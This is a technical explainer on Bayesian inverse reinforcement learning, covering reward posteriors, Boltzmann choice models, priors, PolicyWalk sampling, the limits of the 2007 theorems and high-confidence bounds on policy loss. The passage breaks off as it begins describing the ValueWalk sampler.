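# Bayesian inference of reward functions and high-confidence bounds on policy performance

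## What a distribution over reward functions is, and what a performance bound claims

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. It produces a probability distribution over reward functions, which are rules that assign a number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for states the person wants more. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have worked on it since the 2000s. Some also use the distribution to bound how badly a machine might perform when nobody has been able to write down its goal.

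People usually have robots learn from demonstrations because it is easier to show a task than to specify it. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, list elder care among the applications. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. A nurse can demonstrate the lift but would struggle to say how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid one jolt to the patient's back, and a reward function has to specify that trade-off. Before using the robot on patients, the hospital will want to know how much worse its lift could be than the best possible one by the nurse's standards, even though nobody has measured those standards.

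### States, policies and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (where the robot's arms are, how the patient is lying) and the agent takes an action. The next state then follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. If R is the reward function, the value of a policy π is the expected total reward along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

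V_R(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Q*_R(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q*_R.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for it. Economists had been working on a very similar problem since the 1980s, for instance trying to infer workers' preferences from the job offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' model of such choices and one common form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same model described in different terms.

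### Why behaviour never singles out one reward

Ng and Russell found that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. The simplest example is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, including the nurse's, so it fits any behaviour.

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every policy's value by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

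Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state. For example, the robot might collect a bonus for each step towards the bed and lose it for each step away. Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the discounted second step, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the trajectory began, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that scaling and shaping both preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes something more about the environment.

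Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment with four states. The expert's action in one state leads back to that state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. The expert might value the first state or one of the other two, and any of these preferences would reasonably explain the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much optimal behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward function, and it is a lot. One can give each state an arbitrary new value and adjust the rewards to fit, provided the same actions stay best. Two reward functions can therefore have the same best policy but differ greatly in how much worse the other policies are. This is a problem for performance bounds, because they limit how much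 worse a policy can be than the best one.

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by looking for a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also penalised large rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Bayesian inference instead keeps all the candidate rewards and assigns them probabilities.

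### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann-rational choice model

Let D be the demonstrations, a list of states and the actions the person took in them. Bayes' rule for rewards is then

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

The left-hand side of Bayes' rule is the reward posterior. The prior P(R) represents beliefs about the reward before seeing the data. The reward class is the set of reward functions that the method treats as possible. A reward function outside this class has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of data can change that probability.

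The term P(D | R), the likelihood, needs a theory of how people choose. Perfect choice is too strict, because a single slip by the nurse would then give the nurse's true reward a likelihood of zero. Most work in this line uses the Boltzmann-rational choice model instead, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*_R(s, b))

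The sum runs over all available actions b. The inverse temperature β (some papers write α or c) is how reliably the person is assumed to choose the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best action.

The exponential form is convenient, but it can also be derived. Kang shows that the choice probabilities take this softmax form if each option's value includes a random disturbance that only the person sees, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (which is roughly bell-shaped), and the person picks the option with the highest total. The same form results if the person deliberately randomises and receives a bonus for being unpredictable. No record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations. Kang's version matches the one above for a one-off decision, but in a sequence of decisions it lets the person expect to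 keep choosing noisily, whereas Q* assumes perfect choices after the present one.

Ramachandran and Amir, whose 2007 sampling algorithm founded the Bayesian approach, multiply these probabilities over all the observed choices to get the likelihood of a whole demonstration. This assumes that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than, say, experimenting, and that the demonstrator follows the same policy throughout. A nurse who gets better at the lift over the afternoon violates the second assumption. The probabilities of moving from one state to another cancel out of the posterior, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because they are the same under every reward. They still affect the posterior indirectly through Q*, which depends on them. An analyst who does not know them can estimate Q* from sampled moves instead, as Brown and Niekum did for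 a simulated driving task.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a person makes a single choice between A and B and nothing follows it, so Q* equals the reward. The reward class contains two functions. One assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, and the other assigns 0 to A and 1 to B. β is 1, and each function has a prior probability of 0.5.

If A is the better option, the person picks it with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. If B is better, the person picks A with probability 0.27. Now the person picks A. The posterior probability that A is better comes to

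0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. After three choices of A, the odds are e³, or roughly 20 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95.

That 0.95 depends as much on the analyst's assumption about the person's reliability, β, as on the observed choices. With β = 5, a single choice of A would have given 0.993, while with β = 0, even a thousand choices of A would have left the probability at 0.5.

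The reward class matters just as much. Admit zero reward as an additional candidate and give all three the same prior weight. Zero reward predicts coin tosses, so it assigns three choices of A a probability of 0.125, against 0.39 if A is better and 0.02 if B is better. The posterior probability that A is better falls from 0.95 to 0.73, and zero reward takes 0.23. The person has done nothing different. (Zero reward, which perfect behaviour could never rule out, is at least losing ground here. A noisy chooser's consistency is evidence that the options really differ.)

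### What more data can settle

Some candidate rewards can't be distinguished, however many choices are observed. For example, a reward under which A is worth 2 and B is worth 1 predicts exactly the same choices as one under which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between action values. The ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore always equals the ratio of their priors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the ambiguity in longer tasks to the same cause, and adds a normalisation that picks one representative from each set of indistinguishable rewards by convention, without adding information about the person.

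Skalse and Abate show the exact extent of the problem. When β is known, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that leaves the expected reward unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for very general state and action spaces under the entropy-based model, where rewards may also differ freely on events of probability zero. Knowing β also fixes the reward's scale, because doubling the reward makes the person's choices visibly more consistent. But doubling β has the same effect, so behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward, and an analyst who is unsure of β is also unsure of the scale.

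The posterior therefore narrows to a set of rewards. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove this in *KD-BIRL* for their method, which estimates the likelihood from earlier tasks with known rewards. Its posterior contracts to the equivalence class of the true reward as demonstrations accumulate. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a Bayesian method of this kind.

This leftover ambiguity does limited damage to bounds. Potential shaping changes the values of the best policy and any other policy by the same amount, so the gap between them is unchanged. So if β is right, all the rewards that remain possible after infinite data agree on how much a given policy loses in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Skalse and Abate show that these rewards can disagree if the environment changes. For example, a reward learned with one type of hospital bed might rank lifts wrongly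 with another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this dependence to reduce the ambiguity by observing the same agent in several environments. In one of their settings, a small number of well-chosen environments removes all the ambiguity that experiments can remove.

### What a high-confidence bound might mean

The policy whose performance is to be bounded is the evaluation policy, π_eval. It may come from the demonstrations, or an engineer may have written it by hand. Its policy loss under a reward R is the value of the best policy minus its own value:

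loss(π_eval, R) = max_π V_R(π) − V_R(π_eval)

A high-confidence bound is a claim that this loss is at most some number b under the true reward. Nobody ever observes that reward, whereas ordinary policy evaluation has a log of past rewards to work from. The loss also depends on the scale of the reward, so multiplying the reward by a positive constant can make the loss of the same imperfect policy arbitrarily small or large. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by convention. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng did in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

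Even then, a claim such as "the loss is at most b, with 95% confidence" has at least three readings.

One is a posterior probability. After three choices of A in the example, the policy "always take A" has a loss of 0 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.05. Brown and Niekum's bound is of this type. They draw rewards from the posterior, compute the loss under each, and bound a high quantile of those losses, known in finance as the value at risk. The claim is about these particular demonstrations and is conditional on the prior, the reward class and β.

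The bound can also be read as a claim about coverage, which is how often it contains the true loss over repeated trials, each with fresh demonstrations. In the example of A and B, suppose we declare the chosen option better in every trial where a person makes the same choice three times. If people choose with β = 1, we are right in 95% of those trials. If their β is actually 0.2, we are right in 65%, but the posterior would still be 0.95. Brown and Niekum checked coverage by simulation, in 200 random grid worlds whose true rewards they knew. In one version of the experiment, their bound on the 95th percentile of loss held in 98% of trials. That is a good result, but the test favored the method because they drew the true rewards from the same class that the method searched, and the simulated demonstrators were optimal, as the high β they chose assumes.

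A worst-case bound, finally, uses no probability over rewards and must hold for every reward in the class. The worst-case loss of "always take A" is 1 both before and after the data, because the reward that favours B remains in the class however improbable it becomes. To get a useful bound, the demonstrations have to constrain the loss in some other way. Brown and Niekum use feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of each feature along a policy's trajectories. If the demonstrator is optimal, the loss cannot exceed the largest difference in any single feature between the demonstrator's totals and those of the evaluation policy. This bound needs no prior or β, but it requires an optimal demonstrator, an accurate estimate of that demonstrator's feature totals and a true reward built from the listed features. It is often loose because a very implausible reward determines its value.

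So each reading has its own premises about the reward class and about how people choose, and one guarantee may depend on a premise that another doesn't need. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human choice will ever be entirely free of error. It therefore matters which premises a bound uses and how much the bound changes when one of them is somewhat wrong. With six feature weights, an engineer can examine the premises one at a time. It is much less clear whether anyone can do this when the reward class is a large neural network.

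## Inferring a reward posterior from demonstrations

Bayes' rule defines the reward posterior, but an analyst still has to choose a likelihood, a prior, a sampler, and a rule for turning the samples into a policy. Ramachandran and Amir specified all four in 2007, with more than one option for the prior. Many later methods replace one or two of these parts and keep the overall design. Two theorems in the 2007 paper hold under narrower conditions than its text suggests, which matters to anyone who wants to base a bound on the samples.

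The setting is a Markov decision process with N states and known transition probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state, both to avoid overfitting and because demonstrations usually contain little information about the value of an action in itself. A reward function is then a list of N numbers, each between −R_max and R_max.

### The likelihood and its normaliser

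For observed choices (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, the 2007 likelihood is

P(D | R) = (1/Z) · exp( β Σ_i Q*_R(s_i, a_i) )

The sum adds the optimal action values of all the person's actions. Z is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities of all possible choices sum to 1. Ramachandran and Amir treat Z as a constant and drop it because their sampler only uses ratios of posterior densities, in which constants cancel.

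Z depends on the reward function. In the Boltzmann-rational choice model, each observed choice has its own normaliser, Σ_b exp(β Q*_R(s_i, b)), which is larger under rewards that make all the actions valuable. Without the normaliser, a reward function scores higher for making the observed action good, even if it makes the alternatives just as good. Since raising a state's reward can never lower Q*, the most probable reward function under a uniform prior would then be R_max in every state, whatever the person did. With the normaliser included, that function predicts random choices and is less probable than any reward function that explains the behaviour better.

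*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives an easily computed example of how omitting the normaliser distorts the posterior. A person shows a robot arm the angle at which to carry a cup, and the robot considers two reward functions, one for holding the cup horizontally and one for holding it vertically. The horizontal reward has larger penalties. Its best angle scores −5, while even the worst angle under the vertical reward scores −1.57. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontal and β is 1, the posterior probability of the horizontal reward is 0.03 without the normaliser and 0.95 with it.

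Hoegerman and Losey prove that one can ignore the normaliser if it is the same for every reward. For weighted sums of features with weight vectors of length 1, they find that this happens only if the feature totals of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, which is hard to arrange in practice. They also simulated three robot tasks, with 100 simulated people per task who each gave three demonstrations. Ignoring the normaliser gave the least accurate reward estimates in all three. (Their model normalises over whole trajectories, where the sum is much harder to compute than over a handful of actions.)

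Later work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning generally restores the normaliser for each state, which gives the softmax formula. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the softmax as the 2007 likelihood. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call the original form ad hoc and "probably the weakest point in this approach". Their version uses the softmax and puts a prior on β, so the sampler infers the person's reliability along with the reward.

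In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), the same two researchers also describe the softmax as hard to justify and propose a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. The analyst first infers which policies the demonstrator might be following, then computes the loss of each policy under each candidate reward, and uses the prior on those losses to weight the rewards. This avoids the softmax, but the analyst still has to specify in advance how competent the demonstrator is likely to be.

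### Priors

Ramachandran and Amir propose several priors, most of which treat the states' rewards as independent. The uniform prior gives every value between −R_max and R_max the same density. For an analyst who doesn't want to set a maximum, they suggest a density of 1 for every possible list of rewards, but the resulting posterior can't be normalised. Adding the same constant to every state's reward leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the posterior never falls off in that direction and its integral is infinite.

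In many tasks, most states have almost no reward. A Gaussian prior on each state's reward r, with density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), represents this. So does a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), whose sharper peak at zero and longer tails suit tasks with a few large rewards among many negligible ones. For planning tasks where a few goal states have high reward and the rest have very little, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta prior with density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/R_max. This density peaks at both ends of the reward range.

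Independence has a cost. If no demonstration passes near a state, and no plausible plan would either, the posterior for that state's reward is almost identical to the prior. The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links neighbouring states:

P(R) ∝ exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s) )

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, neighbours tend to have similar rewards when J is negative. Ramachandran and Amir designed this prior for adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. A state consists of the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether a door is locked. Once the agent is picking up the treasure, the locked door no longer matters, so two states that differ only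 in the door should have similar rewards.

The priors also connect the method to older, non-Bayesian methods. Ng and Russell's algorithm penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, and the logarithm of a Laplace prior is such a penalty. Ramachandran and Amir state without proof that, if the analyst knows the expert's whole policy and it is optimal, Ng and Russell's answer is the MAP reward under a Laplace prior. The penalty matches, but Ng and Russell also maximise the gap between the best and second-best actions, and the 2007 likelihood has no term for the second-best action when its normaliser is dropped.

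If the demonstrator is assumed to always act optimally and the prior over rewards is Gaussian, the posterior is that Gaussian restricted to the rewards under which every observed action is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) shows that finding the posterior's peak is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably.

### PolicyWalk

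For the Boltzmann likelihood no formula gives the posterior mean, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

1. Start from a random reward vector R and compute its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between working out the values of the current policy and switching to a better action wherever there is one.
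2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R̃ at random.
3. Compute the action values of the old policy π under the new reward R̃.
4. If no action in any state beats the one that π takes, π is still optimal and these values are Q*. Otherwise, run policy iteration again, starting from π.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}, and otherwise stay at R. Go back to step 2.

Under the last rule, the walk always accepts a reward more probable than the current one, and it accepts a reward with a third of the current one's density with probability 1/3.

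The saving comes from steps 3 and 4. Evaluating the likelihood at a new point requires Q*, and finding Q* from scratch means solving the whole planning problem. For a fixed policy, though, the values are a linear function of the rewards:

V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

Here I is the identity matrix and T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π. If R̃ differs from R by δ in one state, the new values equal the old ones plus δ times one column of the inverse matrix. When the optimal policy changes, it usually changes in only a few states, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find the new one.

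The sampler still needs a lot of computation. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it may have to solve a planning problem thousands of times, and they avoid this by sampling action values and computing the rewards from them. There is also some evidence that the original walk converged slowly. A walk's starting point stops affecting its results once it has run for long enough, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found in exploratory trials that the starting point affected the results of the 2007 method more than anything else, so they started it from Ng and Russell's solution.

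### What the rapid-mixing theorem covers

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps if R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This condition excludes most of the posteriors anyone would want, although they remark that it "is not really a restriction" because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards.

The theory of such walks is strongest for log-concave densities, whose logarithm never curves upwards. Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, give polynomial bounds for a very similar grid walk under this assumption. The 2007 posterior has the opposite shape. Choi and Kim prove that Q*_R is a convex function of the reward, and with a uniform prior the logarithm of the 2007 posterior is just a sum of such functions plus a constant. Ramachandran and Amir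 therefore use a lemma that tolerates a limited departure from concavity. Suppose the log-density misses concavity by at most κ and changes by at most L times the largest change in any state's reward. The walk then settles in

O( N² R_max² L² e^{2κ} log 1/ε )

steps. Their proof takes κ = 2βN·R_max/(1 − γ), which allows for N observed choices. If R_max is proportional to 1/N and β is fixed, κ no longer depends on N. L grows in proportion to N, and the whole expression reduces to N² log 1/ε.

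The same condition also limits how far the posterior can move from the uniform prior. Every action value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so the log-likelihood of N choices lies between −κ/2 and κ/2. No reward function can therefore be more than e^κ times as probable as any other, and the posterior stays within that constant factor of the prior however large the problem gets. With 1,000 states, R_max = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, for example, two actions can differ in value by at most 0.02, so the modelled person picks the better one at most 50.5% of the time. Such a person's demonstrations contain very little information, so a random walk can cover the posterior quickly.

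Rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't help. Ramachandran and Amir point out that multiplying a single reward function by 1,000 leaves its optimal policy unchanged, but the sampler has already drawn from the posterior for a demonstrator who chooses almost at random. Behaviour depends on the product of β and the reward, so if rewards of up to 1 are shrunk by a factor of N, β must rise from 1 to N to describe the same behaviour. The proof, however, holds β fixed. If β rises with N, κ grows in proportion to N and the bound grows exponentially. With γ = 0.9, ten states already give κ = 200 and a factor of e⁴⁰⁰. κ also grows with the number of observed choices, so adding demonstrations has a similar effect.

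PolicyWalk may still converge quickly in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this when the data have strongly shaped the posterior, so an analyst has to check convergence separately each time.

### Which rewards to allow

The reward class affects both how much computation sampling takes and how likely the class is to contain the true reward. In a fixed, finite environment, the most permissive choice is a separate reward value for each state. This class contains the true reward if that reward depends only on the state and lies within the assumed range. However, it has as many unknowns as states, and learning about one state's reward gives no information about another's unless the prior links them.

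Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a maze with three goal squares and some lava. When the expert demonstrated repeatedly in the same maze, it always walked to the nearest goal, and the posterior mean did not reveal all the goals. Two demonstrations in each of three mazes, which their algorithm chose to be informative, were enough to locate all the goals.

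Most applications use a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w their weights. Choi and Kim simulated a car race with 3,150 states whose reward needs only five weights: one for reaching the goal, one for leaving the track and three for different speeds. A modest number of observed choices can reveal a lot about five weights, and the weights carry over to any other track with the same features. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that the computation needed for sampling had typically limited Bayesian methods to small problems like this, often with hand-crafted features. The weighted sum relies on a strong assumption, that the list of features is complete and their effects add up.

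Often they don't. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, simulated a driver who goes as fast as possible except near police vehicles. High speed is good in one place and bad in another, so no fixed weight on speed plus a fixed weight on distance to the police can represent what the driver wants. They use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel defines how similar two states are:

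k(x, x′) = v · exp( −½ Σ_j λ_j (x_j − x′_j)² )

Here x and x′ are the feature lists of the two states, v is the overall variance of the reward and λ_j is the relevance of feature j. The method learns v and each λ_j from the demonstrations. If λ_j is close to zero, states can differ in feature j and still have nearly the same reward. To save computation, the method estimates the reward only at the states the demonstrations visit and at some random ones, then interpolates the rest.

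Their main test was a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The true reward was positive in cells close to both of two particular colours, negative in cells close to only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process found rewards whose optimal policies performed as well as those for the true reward. Linear methods improved with more data but still performed worse. On the simulated highway with discrete features, the Gaussian process had a modest advantage on the training roads and a large one on new roads. This suggests that the linear methods had fitted the demonstrated behaviour with the wrong features.

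Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and they expect linear methods to do about as well when good features are available. A more important limitation for performance bounds is that their method, which uses the richest of these reward classes, produces a point estimate rather than a reward posterior, so it can't give the probability that a policy does badly. They search for the most probable combination of rewards and kernel settings, with random restarts in some cases because the search can get stuck, and use the Gaussian process mean for all other states. They mention that the Gaussian process variance could support a more cautious policy but leave that to future work.

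### Why the mean reward gives the lowest expected loss

To choose a policy from the posterior, Ramachandran and Amir average the sampled rewards and find the optimal policy for that average. This avoids searching through policies under thousands of rewards at once, and the proof that it works is short.

Fix a policy π and a start state s. Its value is a weighted sum of the rewards, V_R^π(s) = w(s, π)·R, where w(s, π) is a row of the matrix (I − γT^π)⁻¹ and lists how often π is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so

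E[V_R^π(s)] = w(s, π)·E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π under the mean reward. The expected loss is the expected value of the best policy for each reward minus this quantity:

E[loss] = E[max_π′ V_R^π′(s)] − V^π_{E[R]}(s)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore the one with the highest value under E[R].

The argument holds whenever value is linear in the reward, the expectations exist, and the environment's transition probabilities are the same under every reward. It does not depend on a Boltzmann model, a particular prior or a small reward class. It also holds for a posterior over neural networks, but one has to average the networks' outputs rather than their weights, because the reward isn't a linear function of the weights. If the posterior is wrong, the policy minimises the expected loss under that wrong posterior.

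### The claim for all norms

The theorem that Ramachandran and Amir printed is more general. They collect the losses from every start state into one vector and measure its size by a p-norm, which raises each loss to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. They claim that the mean reward's policy minimises the expected size for every p. This is true for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the losses, but it fails for larger p.

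A counterexample has two start states and two equally likely reward functions, X and Y. The agent chooses between actions a and b in state 1, and between c and d in state 2. Each action leads to a different outcome, and the losses are as follows.

| Action | Loss under X | Loss under Y |
|---|---|---|
| a (state 1) | 1 | 0 |
| b (state 1) | 0 | 10 |
| c (state 2) | 0 | 0.9 |
| d (state 2) | 1 | 0 |

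The optimal policy for the mean reward takes a in state 1, where its expected loss is 0.5 and the other action's is 5, and c in state 2, where its expected loss is 0.45 and d's is 0.5. But d is the better choice in state 2 if we minimize the expected 2-norm of the loss vector. With a and c, the loss vector is (1, 0) under X and (0, 0.9) under Y, so the expected norm is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. With a and d, it is (1, 1) under X and (0, 0) under Y, so the expected norm is (1.41 + 0)/2 = 0.71. Action d is also better for every p-norm with p above about 1.08.

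This is because, for p above 1, two losses of 1 under the same reward function count for less than 2. A policy can therefore do better when its losses coincide, but the mean reward doesn't show which losses coincide. The proof shows that the mean reward's policy has the best expected value in each state separately, which is enough for sums but not for norms that combine the states nonlinearly.

The theorem is correct for the average loss over a distribution of start states, which is usually what matters in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues define their objective as this average, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) restates the theorem only in terms of expected policy loss. An analyst who is more worried about the worst outcomes than about the average needs a criterion other than the mean reward.

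### The case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim argue for using the MAP reward, the single most probable reward function, rather than the posterior mean. The mean averages over the whole reward class, including infinitely many rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal, so that behaviour can be suboptimal under the mean as well.

Their example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the optimal policy is to try to move right in every state. The analyst knows the three middle rewards, sees the optimal action in every state and has to infer the two rewards at the ends. The optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the jump action in the leftmost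 state, and so stays there. Under a uniform prior it also jumps back from the second state. The MAP reward gives the correct policy in both cases.

This is a real failure, but the Gaussian version of the example favours the MAP reward. Choi and Kim centre the two Gaussian priors on the true rewards and restrict both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The prior therefore peaks at the true rewards, but cutting off the tails moves its mean to about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. An agent that believes the two ends are worth nearly the same has good reason to stay at the left one. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimises the loss averaged over the posterior, but it can do badly under any particular reward.

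Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on grid worlds, using the same prior and likelihood for both. The numbers below are the value lost by the learned policy under the true reward, averaged over ten data sets.

| States | Features | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 576 | 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
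| 1,024 | 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

They conclude that the MAP reward was consistently better, both in policy loss and in distance from the true weights. This holds with the Gaussian prior, which they had used to generate the true weights. With the uniform prior, the MAP policy had a higher loss in one of the four problems, and the MAP weights were further from the true weights in all four (4.45 against 3.27 in the first).

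In the car race, both estimates recovered the preferences of a slow driver. For a fast driver, who needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy took 25 steps and the mean policy took 33. Both estimates gave high speed roughly three times its true weight of 0.10 (0.29 for the MAP reward and 0.32 for the mean). Choi and Kim explain that the mean policy spent longer driving fast on the track because the mean gave speed a larger weight relative to reaching the goal.

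If the prior and the likelihood were both correct, no method could beat the mean reward on average over many true rewards, so something else must explain the MAP reward's advantage. The true weights may have been unusual, ten data sets may have been too few, or the demonstrators may not have chosen as the softmax assumes. The sampler may also not have converged to the true posterior mean. Choi and Kim found that it took far longer to converge than their gradient search for the posterior's peak, and they give no results for it with 576 or 1,024 features. In applied work, this difficulty is a fair argument for the MAP reward, which may be more useful when the mean can't be computed.

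Ramachandran and Amir had already considered the MAP reward and preferred the mean, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. The location of a peak also depends on how the analyst parameterizes the reward. Describing the same rewards on a logarithmic scale, for example, moves the peak but doesn't change any probability or expected loss. Whichever estimate is used to choose the policy, calculating how likely that policy is to do badly still requires the full posterior.

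### The experiments of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk, with a uniform prior, on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and true rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Two kinds of simulated expert provided the demonstrations. One had learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value.

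Neither expert chose actions according to the Boltzmann model, and the rewards were not drawn from the prior. The good results show that a somewhat wrong model can still lead to a good policy, but not that the posterior probabilities were accurate, as a high-confidence bound requires.

The 2007 method did worse in a later comparison by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, who tested their own implementation of it against their softmax sampler on random problems and mazes, with 100 runs of each. The softmax sampler found policies clearly better than the demonstrator's, while the 2007 method did not improve on the demonstrator on average and was often significantly worse. They attributed this to the 2007 method's restrictive and ad hoc assumptions. However, their simulated demonstrators followed a softmax, so the test suited their model.

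To test the Ising prior, Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors. The improvement came from knowledge about the task that the demonstrations did not contain, so it can be expected only where neighbouring states have similar rewards.

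Ramachandran and Amir checked the posterior itself only once, on a problem with 16 states. From the reward functions they had generated, they collected those that led the simulated expert to produce the same trajectory, and used these as the true distribution. They then plotted the rewards of two states against each other, for both this collection and the PolicyWalk samples, and judged the two scatter plots to be very close. This is a sound kind of check because it tests the distribution rather than the policy. But a visual match in two of 16 dimensions is weak evidence about the tails of the distribution, which a high-confidence bound depends on.

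## Checking whether a faster approximation still gives the right posterior

PolicyWalk is slow because it may have to solve a new planning problem for every reward function it proposes. This takes little computation on a grid of nine squares, but it is impractical in tasks where only a neural network can represent the action values. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that solving such a task just once can take hours of training.

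Several methods avoid the planning problem, but some of them produce a distribution that is much too narrow, so any performance bound computed from it would be too optimistic.

### From action values back to rewards

Getting from rewards to optimal action values requires planning, but the reverse takes one line. The optimal value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, so the reward is the difference:

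R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′. For example, if moving right has a value of 9, the best action in the next square has a value of 10 and γ is 0.9, then the reward for moving right is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Every table of optimal action values corresponds to exactly one expected reward function, so an analyst can search over action values instead of rewards without excluding any reward function.

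Bajgar and colleagues built their 2024 sampler, ValueWalk, on this. Each step in a finite environment goes as follows:

1. Propose a table of action values Q.
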